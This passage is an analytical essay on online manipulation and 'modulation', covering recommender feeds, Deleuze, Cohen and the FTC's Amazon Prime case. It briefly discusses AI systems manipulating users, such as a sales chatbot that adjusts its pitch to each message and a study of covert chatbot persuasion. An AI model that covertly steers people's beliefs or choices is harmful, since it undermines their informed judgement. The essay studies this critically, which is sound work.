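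He has also argued that a system built to maximise a behaviour cannot be trying to reveal reasons for it, because the first aim crowds out the second. This doesn't seem to follow, because a company can maximise within limits or trade some of the behaviour for something else. Instagram, for example, accepted slightly less time in the feed to respond to taps on "See more". Granting requests is not the same as revealing reasons, but the example shows that one ranking can serve several aims. It is then hard to tell which aim explains a given recommendation.

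Klenk tentatively suggests that the aim of revealing reasons need not be an influencer's only motive, or even the main one, but that it must be robust enough that the influencer would have chosen the same means across a range of circumstances. For a feed, an engineer could take items that the company says it recommends because they are informative, and check whether they keep their place when they are predicted to reduce watch time. Klenk leaves open whose motives count inside a large company.

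### Manipulation through transparency

The philosopher Hao Wang argued in 2022 that explaining how an algorithm works can itself be manipulative. If he is right, manipulation doesn't have to be hidden, and explaining an algorithm won't always reduce it. His example is the FICO score, which over 90% of American lenders use to judge whether people are creditworthy. The kinds of data behind the score are public, and people can learn that paying bills on time raises it. Wang thinks they come to see the score's standards as natural and objective, and stop asking whether the system is fair. Lenders profit because these people become disciplined borrowers.

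Klenk rejects this argument but keeps its conclusion. He says that following norms is an ordinary human trait and that it is unclear why it should count as a weakness. He adds that nobody has shown that an unfair scoring system would be easier to challenge if its workings were secret. In his view, disclosure can be manipulative because of the company's reason for choosing a particular way to disclose. Suppose the company can explain its algorithm in a text or in a short video. It manipulates people if it picks the video because it will make them like the company, but not if it picks the video because they will understand it better.

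Defenders of the hiddenness test can reply that viewers assume an explanatory video is there to explain, so a video made to win their affection has a hidden purpose, even if every sentence in it is true. Susser and colleagues could therefore agree with Klenk about most such videos. The two views differ only when the company is open about wanting to be liked. The video then resembles ordinary advertising, and people already disagree about whether that is manipulative. The example does little to refute the hiddenness test, but it does show that accurate disclosure can be part of a manipulative practice.

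So a platform that has a "why am I seeing this?" page may still be manipulating its users. Klenk cites a 2021 study by Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues in which telling people that an advertisement was personalised did not significantly change their decisions. An investigator should ask whether users who have read the page can predict what would change their feed.

### Manipulation that nobody intended

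Engineers often don't know what a system will do once it is trained. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024) gives a hypothetical example. An Instagram engineer builds a system to show people videos and advertisements that interest them, and measures interest by viewing time and clicks. After training, the system shows Americans of all kinds far-right videos urging insurrection, along with advertisements for guns, because both fans and horrified opponents keep watching. The engineer didn't intend this, but we might still want to say that something manipulated those viewers.

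Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson, who gave the example, set out the full argument in a chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*. They start from accounts that describe only the effect on the target, which a machine can produce without having a mind. Anne Barnhill, for instance, describes manipulation as directly influencing someone's beliefs, desires or emotions so that she falls short of the ideals for belief, desire or emotion, in ways that are typically not in her interest.

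Barnhill's description of manipulation also fits influences that don't manipulate anyone, such as a streak of mud or the sight of a stranger. In one problem case, Jane is superstitious about cracks in the pavement and mistakes a thin line of mud for a crack. This gives her a false belief, a needless fear and a pointless desire to step around the mud. In another, Daniel has recently left a relationship built on heavy drinking. He sees a stranger who looks like his former partner and is overcome by a longing to drink.

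To fix this, the definition needs another necessary condition. A feature or behaviour manipulates only if its tendency to influence this person, or relevantly similar people, in that way partly explains why it occurs. The effect of the stranger's face on recovering drinkers doesn't explain why he looks the way he does. The Instagram system, by contrast, shows insurrection videos partly because they get people to watch more than they would have rationally chosen to. The same reasoning applies to an advertising algorithm that leads someone to believe in a quick diet plan when experience should have taught her otherwise.

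Even the repaired account applies very widely. Suppose a biscuit recipe stays on the market because people eat more of the biscuits than they think wise. The recipe influences them for the worse, and that tendency helps to explain why shops still sell it. The account therefore implies that the biscuit manipulates people, which sounds strange. Pepp and colleagues might accept this, since they are willing to say that advertising as an institution can manipulate. They are also unsure that the everyday concept has a single correct analysis, and they prefer to argue that a concept without intentions is more practical. It lets regulators identify systems that repeatedly do this kind of damage without having to prove what anyone was thinking. They place responsibility on companies, which they think should take precautions before releasing potential manipulators.

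### What can be measured in a machine

Carroll and colleagues describe four axes along which definitions of manipulation differ (incentives, intent, covertness and harm) and ask how researchers could measure each one in an AI system. They do not choose among the definitions.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would raise the reward it receives in training. Researchers can look for such incentives by drawing a causal diagram of the system and its users. The diagram's reliability depends on what they include in it, and it can be unclear where a user's beliefs end and her preferences begin. An incentive also doesn't prove that a system manipulates people, since it may never learn the rewarded behaviour. A language model can also pick up manipulative habits by imitating human writing, even if nothing in its objective rewards them.

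Intent is meant to separate systems that reliably act on an incentive from those that produce the same behaviour by accident. Carroll and colleagues use the word without implying that the system has a mind. One definition they discuss, by Henry Ashton, requires that the system had alternatives, could observe the result, predicted that its action would cause it, and benefited from it. The app in the dieting example could have shown cooking videos instead, it observes which videos the user finishes, and finished videos raise its score. But its model predicts only whether she will finish the next video, not how six weeks of dieting videos will affect her. On Ashton's definition, the app therefore does not intend to deepen her interest in dieting, even though it does deepen it.

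Another approach is to change the effects of the system's recommendations and see whether it adapts. Suppose engineers retrained a ranking system in a simulation where dieting videos no longer held people's attention. If it then stopped promoting those videos, that would suggest it had been promoting them to hold attention. Such tests need access that companies rarely give to outsiders. Researchers also have not agreed on how much planning counts as intent.

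Carroll and colleagues define covertness as the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change her. Unlike Susser and colleagues, they do not ask whether anyone meant to hide it. The simplest way to measure covertness is to ask users, but they may be wrong, and a question such as "did the app push you towards dieting videos?" encourages them to say yes. Testing whether people can predict the system's behaviour partly avoids these problems, but it remains unclear what they would have to know to count as aware. A user might know that a recommender is running but not what it was trained to do, and hardly anyone could describe how it made a particular choice.

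Judging harm requires a baseline. On one definition, an action harms someone if she would have been better off overall without it. But "without it" could mean a feed in order of posting, a random feed, a competitor's feed or no platform at all. Comparing the user with her earlier self is no better, because people change anyway, often for good reasons such as having read the news. Carroll and colleagues see some promise in asking people what they want from the system, for example how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month, and asking afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. This lets the user make some of the judgement, but it doesn't remove the problem, since she may approve of a change only because it has altered her standards.

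Leaving out an axis also causes problems. If we call an influence manipulative whenever it is covert, harmful and rewarded by the objective, then a system that happened on such behaviour once while trying random actions would count as a manipulator. Requiring intent as well would exclude that accident, but intent is the hardest axis to measure.

### Four verdicts on the dieting videos

The table applies the four accounts to the dieting feed without assuming anything about the woman's attitude to the videos. It uses Noggle's Mistake Account to represent trickery and pressure.

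| Account | Is it manipulation? | Fact that decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Not on the known facts | Whether the operator meant to hide how her pauses shape the feed |
| Mistake (Noggle) | Depends on her | Whether the feed works by distorting her attention or by getting her to watch against her better judgement |
| Indifference (Klenk) | Yes | The app picks videos for predicted finishes and shares, not to show her reasons |
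| Intention-free (Pepp and colleagues) | Depends on her and on the ranking | Whether the videos make her choices worse, and rank highly partly because they do this to viewers like her |

If she is trying to lose weight and the videos help, neither the Mistake Account nor the intention-free account counts the feed as manipulation. If she is recovering from an eating disorder and watches although she believes she shouldn't, the Mistake Account does count it as manipulation, and the intention-free account probably does too. The same is true for the woman who finds the videos appalling and keeps watching. The answer on hidden influence could also change. If staff learned that users in recovery were getting stuck on these videos, left the ranking alone, and kept telling users that the feed showed "what you love", the company would be knowingly relying on a false assumption, and the case that it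 intended to hide its influence would be much stronger.

Only the indifference view gives a definite yes, and an investigator could reach that answer from the company's documents without meeting the woman. But the same formula chose her cooking videos, so on this view they are equally manipulative, and it cannot explain why the dieting videos are more worrying. The view is more useful for deciding whether to examine a system closely than for establishing what the system did to someone.

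A finding of manipulation needs evidence about the user herself. An investigator could ask how many dieting videos she would like to see each day before telling her how many she gets, then give her a working control over the number and see whether she uses it. If she asks for 40, manipulation is hard to establish. If she asks for five, keeps finishing 40 and wishes she didn't, the company is probably profiting from a gap between her judgement and her behaviour. The company's records could then show whether dieting videos also keep other users watching after they have asked to see fewer, and whether the videos rank so high partly for that reason.

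## Testing for modulation: is behaviour adjusted continuously through feedback?

The app's logs show that the dieting feed kept changing in response to the woman's pauses, and that each change affected what she could pause on next. This kind of influence is modulation. The logs can't show whether the feed also manipulates her, because that depends partly on what she thinks of the videos. The term "modulation" entered social theory as a metaphor, in a short essay that never defines it, so turning it into a test takes some work.

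### Moulds and modulation

Gilles Deleuze (1990), in *Postscript on the Societies of Control*, starts from Michel Foucault's description of Europe from the eighteenth to the early twentieth century as a disciplinary society. People passed through a series of enclosed institutions, such as the family, the school, the barracks and the factory, each with its own rules. Deleuze compares these institutions to moulds. A mould gives everyone inside it the same fixed shape, and a person who moves from school to factory starts again in a new mould.

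Deleuze thought a different arrangement had been replacing these institutions since the Second World War. He called it the society of control, a word he took from the novelist William Burroughs. Control works by modulation, which he likens to "a self-deforming cast that will continuously change". His clearest example is pay. Factories already had bonuses, but a modern corporation keeps adjusting each person's salary through challenges and contests, which sets colleagues against one another. Education also never ends, because continuous assessment replaces examinations and lifelong training replaces school.

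Control societies also identify people differently. A disciplinary institution knew each person by a signature and by a number that gave their place in the mass. A control society uses codes, which work as passwords and grant or refuse access to information. Deleuze says that individuals have become "dividuals", meaning roughly that organisations handle a person as separable pieces of data. *Simondon and the technologies of control*, an essay on the dividual, points out that he left the term undeveloped. One of Deleuze's few examples is a kind of medicine that uses coded information to identify people at risk, without any doctor meeting a patient. The video app treats the woman in a similar way, since it has records of her pauses and the videos she finished and doesn't need a view of her as a whole.

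Félix Guattari, Deleuze's frequent co-author, imagined a city in which residents use an electronic card to leave their flat, their street or their neighbourhood. A barrier might reject the card on some days or at certain hours. For Deleuze, the important part is the computer behind the barriers, which tracks where everyone is and "effects a universal modulation".

He was not sure that the new arrangement was worse than what came before. Neighbourhood clinics and day care could give patients new freedom, he wrote, but could also be part of controls as harsh as any confinement. Still, he called the arrangement a system of domination, and he told Toni Negri in an interview that people might one day look back on the harshest confinement as part of "a wonderful happy past". Modulation was therefore a critical term from the start. A test should use it only as a description, because otherwise anyone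 who applies the word has already condemned the practice.

### Where the word came from

Deleuze borrowed the contrast between moulding and modulation from Gilbert Simondon, a French philosopher of technology. In *The Physico-Biological Genesis of the Individual* (1964), Simondon compares a brick mould with a triode, an electron tube once common in amplifiers. A worker presses clay into the mould, the pressures balance within a few seconds, and the brick keeps its shape once it is out. In a triode, the voltage on a metal grid limits how many electrons can flow through the tube. Electrons have so little inertia that the flow settles within billionths of a second, so the current follows the voltage as an engineer keeps changing it. Simondon calls a modulator "a continuous temporal mold".

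Simondon thought the clay played an active part, carrying the force of the worker's push while the walls of the mould only limit where it can go. This fits recommender systems quite well, since a feed can only work with attention that the user is already giving. He also treated moulding and modulation as two ends of a range. A rolling mill falls somewhere between them, because metal passes through it continuously but always comes out with the same profile. So it would be a mistake to look for a sharp line between a feed that updates every minute and one that updates every night.

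However, a feed uses feedback and the triode does not. The woman's pauses help to determine what she sees next, but the electrons do not set the voltage on the grid. The idea of feedback comes from cybernetics, the study of self-regulating systems that the mathematician Norbert Wiener and others developed in the 1940s. *Control Societies & Platform Logic* (Williams, 2015) describes how often later writers have read Deleuze through Wiener. Simondon is therefore the wrong source to cite for the claim that platforms run on feedback.

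The philosopher Yuk Hui (2015), in *Modulation after Control*, finds a deeper problem in Deleuze's use of the word "modulation". Elsewhere, Deleuze prefers modulation to the view, which goes back to Aristotle, that form is imposed on matter from outside, but in the *Postscript* modulation is how people are dominated. Hui therefore asks whether the society of control realises Deleuze's own philosophy. He also thinks Deleuze paid too little attention to the technology, which mattered a great deal to Simondon.

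Hui argues that control is only one possible outcome of modulation. Blue Labyrinths' *The Politics of Modulation* (2021) quotes his suggestion that new kinds of modulation might help people form democratic groups and develop as individuals, and Hui ends his own article with a practical example from alternative social networks. If he is right, modulation is not bad by definition, and a system that keeps adjusting to its users could leave them with more say over their lives than a rigid one would.

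### How later writers made the idea usable

Deleuze wrote before the web, and his examples are mostly wages, schools and money. *A New Algorithmic Identity* (Cheney-Lippold, 2011) applied the idea to companies that infer who people are from the sites they visit. According to The Society Pages, a sociology site that discussed the article, the software infers both which category a user fits and what defines that category. A company might class someone as male because of their browsing, and later change which kinds of browsing count as male.

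A person's category can therefore change even when her behaviour doesn't. Suppose thousands of people who watch cooking videos also start watching dieting videos. The app may then show the woman more dieting videos, even if her own habits are the same. An investigator who looks only at her record would not find the cause.

*What Privacy Is For*, by the legal scholar Julie Cohen (2013), gives the definition of modulation that is easiest to use. Modulation is a set of processes that continually modify surveillance of a person according to that person's own behaviour. The processes may respond to the person's input, but they follow "logics that ultimately are outside the subject's control". So a "not interested" button does not exempt a feed from the definition if the company decides what pressing it does.

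Strictly, this definition is about changes in the attention companies pay to someone, not in what that person sees. But Cohen also describes a process of continual feedback in which companies fit stimuli to a person's existing inclinations and push those inclinations in profitable directions. That is close to what a recommender system does. She also insists that people take part willingly, because they get discounts, convenience or status in return. So someone can enjoy a feed, and even have asked for it, and still be subject to modulation.

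Cohen also fears that liberal democracy is giving way to "modulated democracy", in which citizens gradually lose the ability to form and pursue worthwhile aims of their own. She compares the modulated society to a rheostat, a device like a dimmer switch, because it keeps adjusting the information around each person to that person's comfort level. She argues that citizens need some discomfort, or they will have no reason to improve anything.

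The comparison fits some feeds badly. A system tuned to finished videos will show whatever viewers finish, including videos that appal them, and many social media users would not call it too comfortable. Cohen's worry about citizenship could still be right, since people who are constantly upset may also be poor at forming their own aims. But it is a prediction about whole societies, so no record of one user's feed could confirm it.

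Rouvroy and Berns (2013), in *Algorithmic Governmentality and Prospects of Emancipation*, describe three stages by which organisations can govern people without addressing them. The organisations first collect huge amounts of data, mostly traces that people leave without thinking about it. Software then searches the data for correlations, without starting from a hypothesis. Finally, the organisations use the correlations to anticipate what people will do and to act before they do it.

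Rouvroy and Berns expected this last stage to work more and more by changing people's surroundings, as it already did online. Nobody has to forbid anything if the environment makes disobedience "ever less probable". The system combines fragments of data, each too small to mean anything alone, into profiles that cover many people. No one ever asks the person to say what she is or might become. A shop assistant who wants to sell a diet book has to say something to the customer, but an app can just show her more dieting videos.

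A gentler version of the idea comes from research on nudges. Shackell, an information scientist, explains Deleuze's modulation as "like nudging, but everywhere". A canteen that puts fruit at eye level nudges all its customers in the same way, and the fruit stays where it is. In *Hypernudge*, Karen Yeung (2017) coined the title word for nudging that is personalised and continually updated from data about the person. A canteen would be hypernudging if it rearranged its shelves for each customer based on what she had picked up before and what similar customers had bought.

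Stuart Mills (2022), in *Finding the "Nudge" in Hypernudge*, revised this. On his account, a hypernudge is a system of nudges that changes over time, rather than one especially powerful nudge. An investigator therefore has to look for a hypernudge in the series of videos, not in the position of a single dieting video from the third week.

### Six features to check

Together these writers support six features. None of them lists all six.

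| Feature | What an investigator looks for | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous | The adjustment goes on for as long as the person uses the service | Simondon, Deleuze, Cohen |
| Fed by behaviour | What the person does changes what she meets next | Cohen, Yeung |
| Individual | Two people using the same service meet different things | Yeung, Rouvroy and Berns |
| Acts on surroundings | The operator changes the order, timing or presentation of options, and gives no orders | Rouvroy and Berns, Yeung |
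| Probabilistic | Some actions become likelier, but none becomes certain or impossible | Rouvroy and Berns |
| Outside rules | Someone else decides how behaviour turns into changes | Cohen |

"Probabilistic" is the feature with the weakest basis in Deleuze. He never mentions probability in the *Postscript*, and his main illustration is Guattari's barrier, which either opens or stays shut. The idea comes largely from later readers who interpreted him with data mining in mind, so it is a mistake to credit Deleuze with showing that platforms govern by probabilities. The feature still belongs on the list because it describes how ranking works and distinguishes a feed from a locked gate.

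The app can adjust to the woman as an individual without understanding her or even having her name. Cheney-Lippold's shifting categories and Deleuze's dividuals both suggest that the system fits its output to data that stand in for her. For the test, it is enough that her feed differs from her neighbour's because their data differ.

Not all six features matter equally. If nothing keeps adjusting, or if the adjustment ignores what the person does, the practice isn't modulation, though it may be a nudge, a rule or a targeted advertisement. If every feature is present except that the person makes the rules herself, she is regulating herself. For example, a runner might set her phone to play faster songs whenever she slows down. The phone adjusts continuously to her behaviour, but she chose the rule, knows it and can change it. People also install screen-time tools to regulate themselves.

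### Applying the checklist to a feed, a default and a chatbot

The dieting feed has all six features. The ranking kept changing for six weeks, based on the woman's pauses and the videos she finished, so another viewer of the same age would have seen something else. The app gave her no instructions and only changed which videos came up. She could skip any of them. The company, rather than the woman, decided that finishing a video should raise the score of the next one like it.

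The probabilistic feature can be made more exact with the numbers from the original example. At first she saw 10 dieting videos a day, with a 0.40 chance of finishing each. By the end she saw 40, with a 0.55 chance. If these estimates were accurate at both dates, the expected number of finished dieting videos a day rose from 4 to 22:

- at the start, 10 × 0.40 = 4
- after six weeks, if only the number shown had changed, 40 × 0.40 = 16
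- after six weeks, with both changes, 40 × 0.55 = 22

Two-thirds of the increase, 12 videos out of 18, would have happened just because the app showed her more dieting videos. The other 6 come from the higher chance that she finishes each one. She may have become keener on dieting, or the app may just have become better at picking dieting videos she will sit through. We can apply the modulation test without knowing which is true, because it concerns whether the adjustment made her actions more likely, and that can happen without any change in what she wants.

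The adjustment must also have caused the change in her behaviour. She might have started looking for dieting videos anyway, perhaps after a doctor's appointment, and the feed might only have responded to that interest. The best evidence would come from comparing her with similar users whose pauses did not affect their ranking. Without such a comparison, an investigator can show that the app adjusted the feed to her, but not how much this changed her behaviour.

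If the app turns on autoplay by default for every new user and leaves it on until the user turns it off, that is a nudge, possibly a very effective one, but not modulation. The company chose the default, which works through users' surroundings and probably makes them watch more. But it never adjusts, takes no account of what anyone does, and is the same for everybody. It would become modulation if the app varied the gap between videos for each person, shortening it whenever their recent behaviour suggested they were about to leave.

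American teenagers on Instagram can now choose a feed that shows only the accounts they follow, in order of posting. This feed is a more borderline case of modulation. It differs from person to person, changes all day, and depends on which accounts the teenager has chosen to follow. But it changes because other people post, and lingering on a post does not bring more like it. The teenager can also predict what will happen when she unfollows someone. Instagram chose the ordering rule, so she does not control everything, but this feed has very little of the feedback that makes the ordinary feed a case of modulation.

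Personalised persuasion can also be either fixed or continuously adjusted. If a company uses a customer's profile to write her one advertisement for a diet plan, the advertisement doesn't change in response to what she does next. A chatbot that sells the same plan can change its approach with every message she sends. If she mentions money, it may bring up a discount, and if she hesitates, it may bring up her health. The adjustment is continuous and responds to her behaviour, under rules she didn't set.

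The chatbot fits Rouvroy and Berns's account less well, because it addresses her and may give her reasons she can weigh. Its text is part of what she encounters, so the feature about surroundings still applies, if a little awkwardly. A conversation can be both modulation and persuasion. An investigator would have to read the messages to find out whether the reasons are honest.

### Thermostats, teachers and search engines

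An obvious objection is that the concept of modulation is far too broad. Williams's example of a simple feedback modulator is a thermostat, which compares a room's temperature with a target and turns the heating on or off to close the gap. If a thermostat modulates, it is hard to see why anyone should worry about modulation.

The checklist excludes the household thermostat because a thermostat responds to the room's temperature, not to anyone's behaviour, and the householder sets the target. Comparing it with the dieting loop still helps to distinguish two kinds of feedback. A thermostat uses negative feedback, which counteracts any movement away from the target. The dieting loop mostly uses positive feedback, which reinforces whatever is already happening. When she lingers on dieting videos, she sees more of them and has more occasions to linger. But if she grew tired of the videos at 40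 a day and finished fewer of them, their scores would drop and the number would level off. An investigator who arrived then would find a stable feed and might wrongly conclude that nothing had been adjusting it.

Teachers are a harder case because their work seems to have all six features, yet most people don't find it suspicious. A good mathematics teacher watches which problems a pupil gets wrong and sets the next ones accordingly, day after day, by a method the pupil did not choose, and the pupil becomes more likely to solve equations. Deleuze would perhaps accept that this is modulation, given what he wrote about continuous assessment. A search engine also passes the test when it learns from a user's clicks that she means the programming language when she types "python", a change she probably welcomes.

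A seventh feature, that the adjustment serves somebody else's interests, could exclude these cases. Cohen's description would support adding it, since she writes about profit. But the teacher is paid, the search engine sells advertising, and a feed can serve its user and its owner at the same time. The test would then depend on a judgement about whose interests came first, which is what people disagree about.

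It is better to count the teacher's influence as modulation, because modulation describes how an influence works, and plenty of it is harmless or good. The teacher can explain why she set a particular problem, she wants the pupil to need her less over time, and the pupil will probably be glad of it later. These differences matter a great deal to whether the influence is acceptable, but not to whether it adjusts to the pupil. A finding of modulation therefore proves less than many critics of platforms would like.

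### Does the word add anything to "manipulation"?

A sceptic might say that modulation is just manipulation under another name, and this is partly right. Rouvroy and Berns write that the form of government they describe "circumvents and avoids reflexive human subjects", which is very close to how some philosophers define manipulation, as influence that bypasses reason. On Klenk's indifference view, almost any feed tuned to engagement manipulates its users, so both labels would apply to nearly all such feeds.

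The app never asks the woman whether she wants to see more about dieting, but not asking for her opinion is different from interfering with how she forms it. She can still think about the videos when they arrive, decide they are rubbish and skip them. The manipulation test is meant to check whether she manages this, and her feed would count as modulated either way.

Modulation and manipulation can also occur separately in ordinary cases. The mathematics teacher modulates without manipulating. A shop that shows every customer the same false "only two left" on a product page is manipulating them, but it isn't modulating their behaviour. Many other practices will be both, and some of those will also involve a threat.

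### What platforms make possible

Williams thinks that readings of Deleuze based on cybernetics miss half of what control does, because they describe it only as restriction, in which a system holds people to a target. He argues that companies such as Google and Facebook get their power by making new things possible. They provide a base for other people to build on, without knowing in advance what those people will make, and profit from the results. For example, a platform limits what a cookery teacher can post, but it also makes her business possible by letting her reach thousands of pupils, which in the 1990s would have required a publisher or a television station.

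Investigators can use the checklist for part of this, because it covers whether actions become more likely, regardless of whether the person is worse off. A feed that leads someone to a recovery group she would never have found is modulating her just as much as one that leads her to crash diets. An investigator who counts only the options a feed takes away will get a one-sided account of its influence.

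Williams also thinks that much of a platform's power comes from the parts that stay fixed, which is harder to accommodate. He borrows the term "generative entrenchment" from the philosopher William Wimsatt to explain how an arbitrary component becomes necessary once enough other things depend on it. For example, he blames Twitter's old 140-character limit, together with its inflexible way of threading replies, for encouraging outrage. The limit affected everyone who wrote a tweet, but nobody adjusted it to individual users, so it would fail the checklist for the same reason as the autoplay default.

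Williams calls this modulation in the looser sense that a platform's design shapes how people behave. The narrower sense, which requires feedback, is more useful for a test because the looser one would also cover every door and staircase. Under the narrower sense, some of a platform's strongest influences are not modulation, so an investigator who finds no feedback loop should still examine the fixed features.

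### How well does it work?

Writers on control societies tend to describe systems that work. Schools, factories, hospitals and prisons all still exist, and children undergo their continuous assessment inside schools. Deleuze wrote in 1990 that everyone knew these institutions were finished, though he allowed that older methods might return in a modified form. The essay *Periodizing With Control* groups "the control society" with labels such as "the information age" and "the network society", and examines what these pictures of a pure economy of services and information leave out.

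Rouvroy and Berns explicitly deny that people are totally in the grip of these systems, although their vocabulary suggests otherwise. They argue that organisations now approach people through profiles, regardless of what those people can understand or want. However, they also argue that the idea of a "misfire" loses its meaning, because the system absorbs each failure as new data and refines its model. That seems wrong. If the woman is so sick of dieting videos that she deletes the app, the company may learn something from her departure, but it has still lost her. Counting every outcome as the system working would also mean that no evidence could show it had failed.

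Figures published by companies and researchers suggest that platforms influence behaviour unevenly. A company can adjust what people see thousands of times a day and still have only a weak influence on what they do. Narayanan estimates that users engage with very few of the posts that platforms recommend to them, and a change to Instagram's ranking greatly increased sharing outside the app but hardly affected how often people opened it.

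The checklist does not measure how strong the modulation is. If the woman's dieting videos had risen only from 10 a day to 11, for the same reasons, her feed would still have passed. Investigators should therefore report the size of the change alongside the finding, and state what they compared it with.

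## Cases that fit more than one category

A practice that is modulation may also coerce or manipulate people. A common way to decide whether it does is to place it on a single scale from persuasion to coercion, with manipulation in between. This scale comes from debates in the 1980s about advertising and medical consent. In Tom Beauchamp's version, manipulation is any social influence that doesn't use reasons but leaves people's options open.

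### Why one scale is not enough

In Cardiff University's *The Rise of Digital Manipulation* (2024), Klenk objects that nobody agrees where the scale from persuasion to coercion begins and ends. Psychologists often use "persuasion" for any influence, while philosophers reserve it for influence through reasons. The definition of coercion is just as disputed. Klenk also notes that much influence lies between the two ends without being manipulation, such as dressing smartly for a job interview. If a mental health chatbot influences patients by appealing to social stereotypes, an investigator learns very little about that influence by establishing that it is neither persuasion nor coercion.

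Broad definitions don't help classify these cases. Ruohonen, Koskinen and colleagues (2025), in *A Scenario Analysis of Ethical Issues in Dark Patterns and Their Research*, define algorithmic manipulation as an intentional algorithmic attempt to change a person's behaviour, which they admit covers everything from persuasion to coercion. Their definition may still be good enough for deciding which designs deserve an ethical review.

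Another problem is that a scale gives each practice only one position. Suppose an online marketplace threatens to close a seller's shop unless she buys its insurance, and falsely tells her that a regulator requires the insurance. If the shop is her only income, the marketplace is both coercing her and lying to her. Placing the case halfway between manipulation and coercion would make it look milder than coercion, even though it is coercion with a lie added. The scale also can't show whether the marketplace made one threat or kept adjusting its demands for a year.

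The scale is useful for showing how hard an influence is to resist, but it doesn't rank the categories, because a lie can be harder to resist than a threat.

### Three separate questions

Asking three questions and keeping the answers separate works better. The questions combine the tests for coercion, manipulation and modulation, and none of the writers discussed so far proposes them as a set.

- What happened to the person's options?
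- What happened to her deliberation?
- How does the operator produce the influence over time?

Modulation can occur with coercion, manipulation, both or neither. The invented cases below all involve a delivery app and a courier who has no other income.

| What the app does | Coercion? | Manipulation? | Modulation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests streets to wait in, based on which jobs she has accepted | No | No | Yes |
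| Shows her a false "last job tonight" message, and learns when it works on her | No | Yes | Yes |
| Resets her minimum acceptance rate each week to just above last week's, and will close her account if she misses it | Yes | No | Yes |
| Does the same, and falsely tells her that every other courier meets the target | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Warns all couriers that refusing any job will end their account | Yes | No | No |

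The courier in the fourth row can be both coerced and lied to. She understands the threat, as a coerced person must, and the lie affects whether she thinks the target is fair and worth disputing.

Modulation can also make coercion and manipulation more effective. A company that sends everyone the same false message has to guess what will work, while one whose system keeps adjusting the message can find out what works on a particular courier and at what time of night. The lie is the same kind of wrong in both cases, though it probably works more often in the second.

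### Small steps that add up

Modulation often works in steps too small to complain about. In the dieting example, the app raised the woman's daily total by about five videos each week. If the total had jumped from 10 to 40 overnight, she would probably have noticed and might have objected.

Some legal scholars have described a similar problem in American privacy law. They use "privacy nicks" for small intrusions with little immediate risk, such as a doorbell camera or sensors in a watch. The law mostly does not address them because each does too little harm by itself. But as people get used to being watched, they expect less privacy. The legal standard depends partly on what people expect, so it is weaker for the next intrusion.

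So the effects can add up while the baseline moves, and the same could happen with a feed. By the sixth week the woman is comparing 40 dieting videos with the previous week's 35, when the useful comparison is with the 10 she started from. An investigator should measure every change from the same starting date. The analogy isn't perfect, because small losses of privacy come from many companies and agencies, none of which is responsible for the total. A feed has one operator, which can record every step.

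The obvious reply is that she was free at each step, since she could have skipped any video or closed the app on any day. It is hard to see how a series of free choices could add up to an unfree one.

This reply assumes she knew what she was accepting. She saw the videos one at a time but not the trend, and watching a video is different from agreeing to a feed that is one-fifth dieting. The reply also assumes that someone who can refuse each step can undo their combined effect. Suppose a cookery teacher moves a few more pupils each month from her own mailing list to a platform's messaging service for convenience. After three years she can't reach them any other way. A demand she could easily have refused in the first year might now leave her with no acceptable alternative to complying. Small steps can't amount to coercion without a demand, but they can create the dependence that makes a later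 demand coercive.

The total can matter more directly with manipulation. Making a fifth of the woman's feed about dieting might distort her attention, even though no single dieting video does.

The effects of successive steps don't always accumulate, however. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) found that a chatbot's covert arguments moved people by only 0.034 standard deviations (the typical spread of answers), with no clear build-up over time. Anyone who claims that the effects accumulate therefore has to measure it. One fair test is to show the user the total change and offer to reverse all of it at once. If she can return to the first week's feed with one tap and doesn't want to, the reply about free steps looks right.

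### Amazon Prime: hard to leave

Amazon Prime is a subscription for fast delivery, video and other services. In June 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, sued Amazon over how it enrolled people in Prime and how it let them cancel. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, Monetary Relief, and Other Equitable Relief* (2023) called the designs "manipulative, coercive, or deceptive", but did not specify which term applied to which design.

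Amazon used largely the same cancellation process, which it called Iliad, from 2016 to about April 2023. According to the FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2023), cancelling on a computer took four pages and at least six clicks, with fifteen options, while joining took one or two. The "End Membership" button only opened the process. The last page offered five choices, and only the one at the bottom ended the membership immediately.

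For most customers this wasn't coercion. Amazon made leaving tedious, but six clicks is a reasonable amount of effort to save $14.99 a month, and nobody threatened them. Warnings that they would lose unclaimed offers only described what normally happens when people stop paying. Courthouse News' *Judge deals Amazon costly defeat ahead of FTC trial* (2025) reports that Amazon also argued customers could cancel by contacting customer service or using an online chat. But the FTC alleged that Amazon required its staff to send callers back to the online process even though staff could have cancelled for them. A customer who couldn't manage the website and got that answer on the phone may have had no workable way to cancel. Her case is closer to that of the island employer who stops people from building boats.

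The case for manipulation is stronger. In its original complaint, the FTC sorted Iliad's features under four headings, which cover two problems. "Forced action" and "obstruction" cover extra steps, which make an option harder to take. "Interface interference" and "misdirection" cover ways of steering attention. For example, Amazon put warning icons near the option to cancel, and used colour and animation to draw the eye to buttons that kept the membership going. Klenk treats hard-to-cancel subscriptions as exploiting people's habits without deceiving them. That seems too generous here, since some people who pressed "End Membership" and closed the page would have believed they had ended it.

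Part of Iliad was ordinary persuasion. One page gave monthly subscribers a real reason to stay by offering annual billing, which would save them about $41 a year. Vice's *FTC sues Amazon over tricking users into signing up for Prime* cites leaked documents showing that cancellations fell by 14% after Amazon introduced the process. That drop includes people who took a good offer, people who gave up, and people who wrongly thought they had finished cancelling. Amazon's records could help separate these groups. The FTC cited the share of customers who entered Iliad without cancelling, and how many of those then used no Prime service for 30 days, but it redacted both figures in the public version.

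Iliad, Amazon's process for cancelling Prime, was not modulation, because it stayed much the same for about seven years and didn't keep adjusting to the individual. Whether enrolment was modulation is less clear. The FTC alleged that Amazon tried making the enrolment pages clearer in 2018, 2019, 2020 and 2021, and that each time subscriptions fell and executives ordered the changes undone. Those pages were therefore shaped by customers' behaviour, but mainly by that of customers in general. A shopper who had already declined Prime might see a different version, but this is very little individual adjustment.

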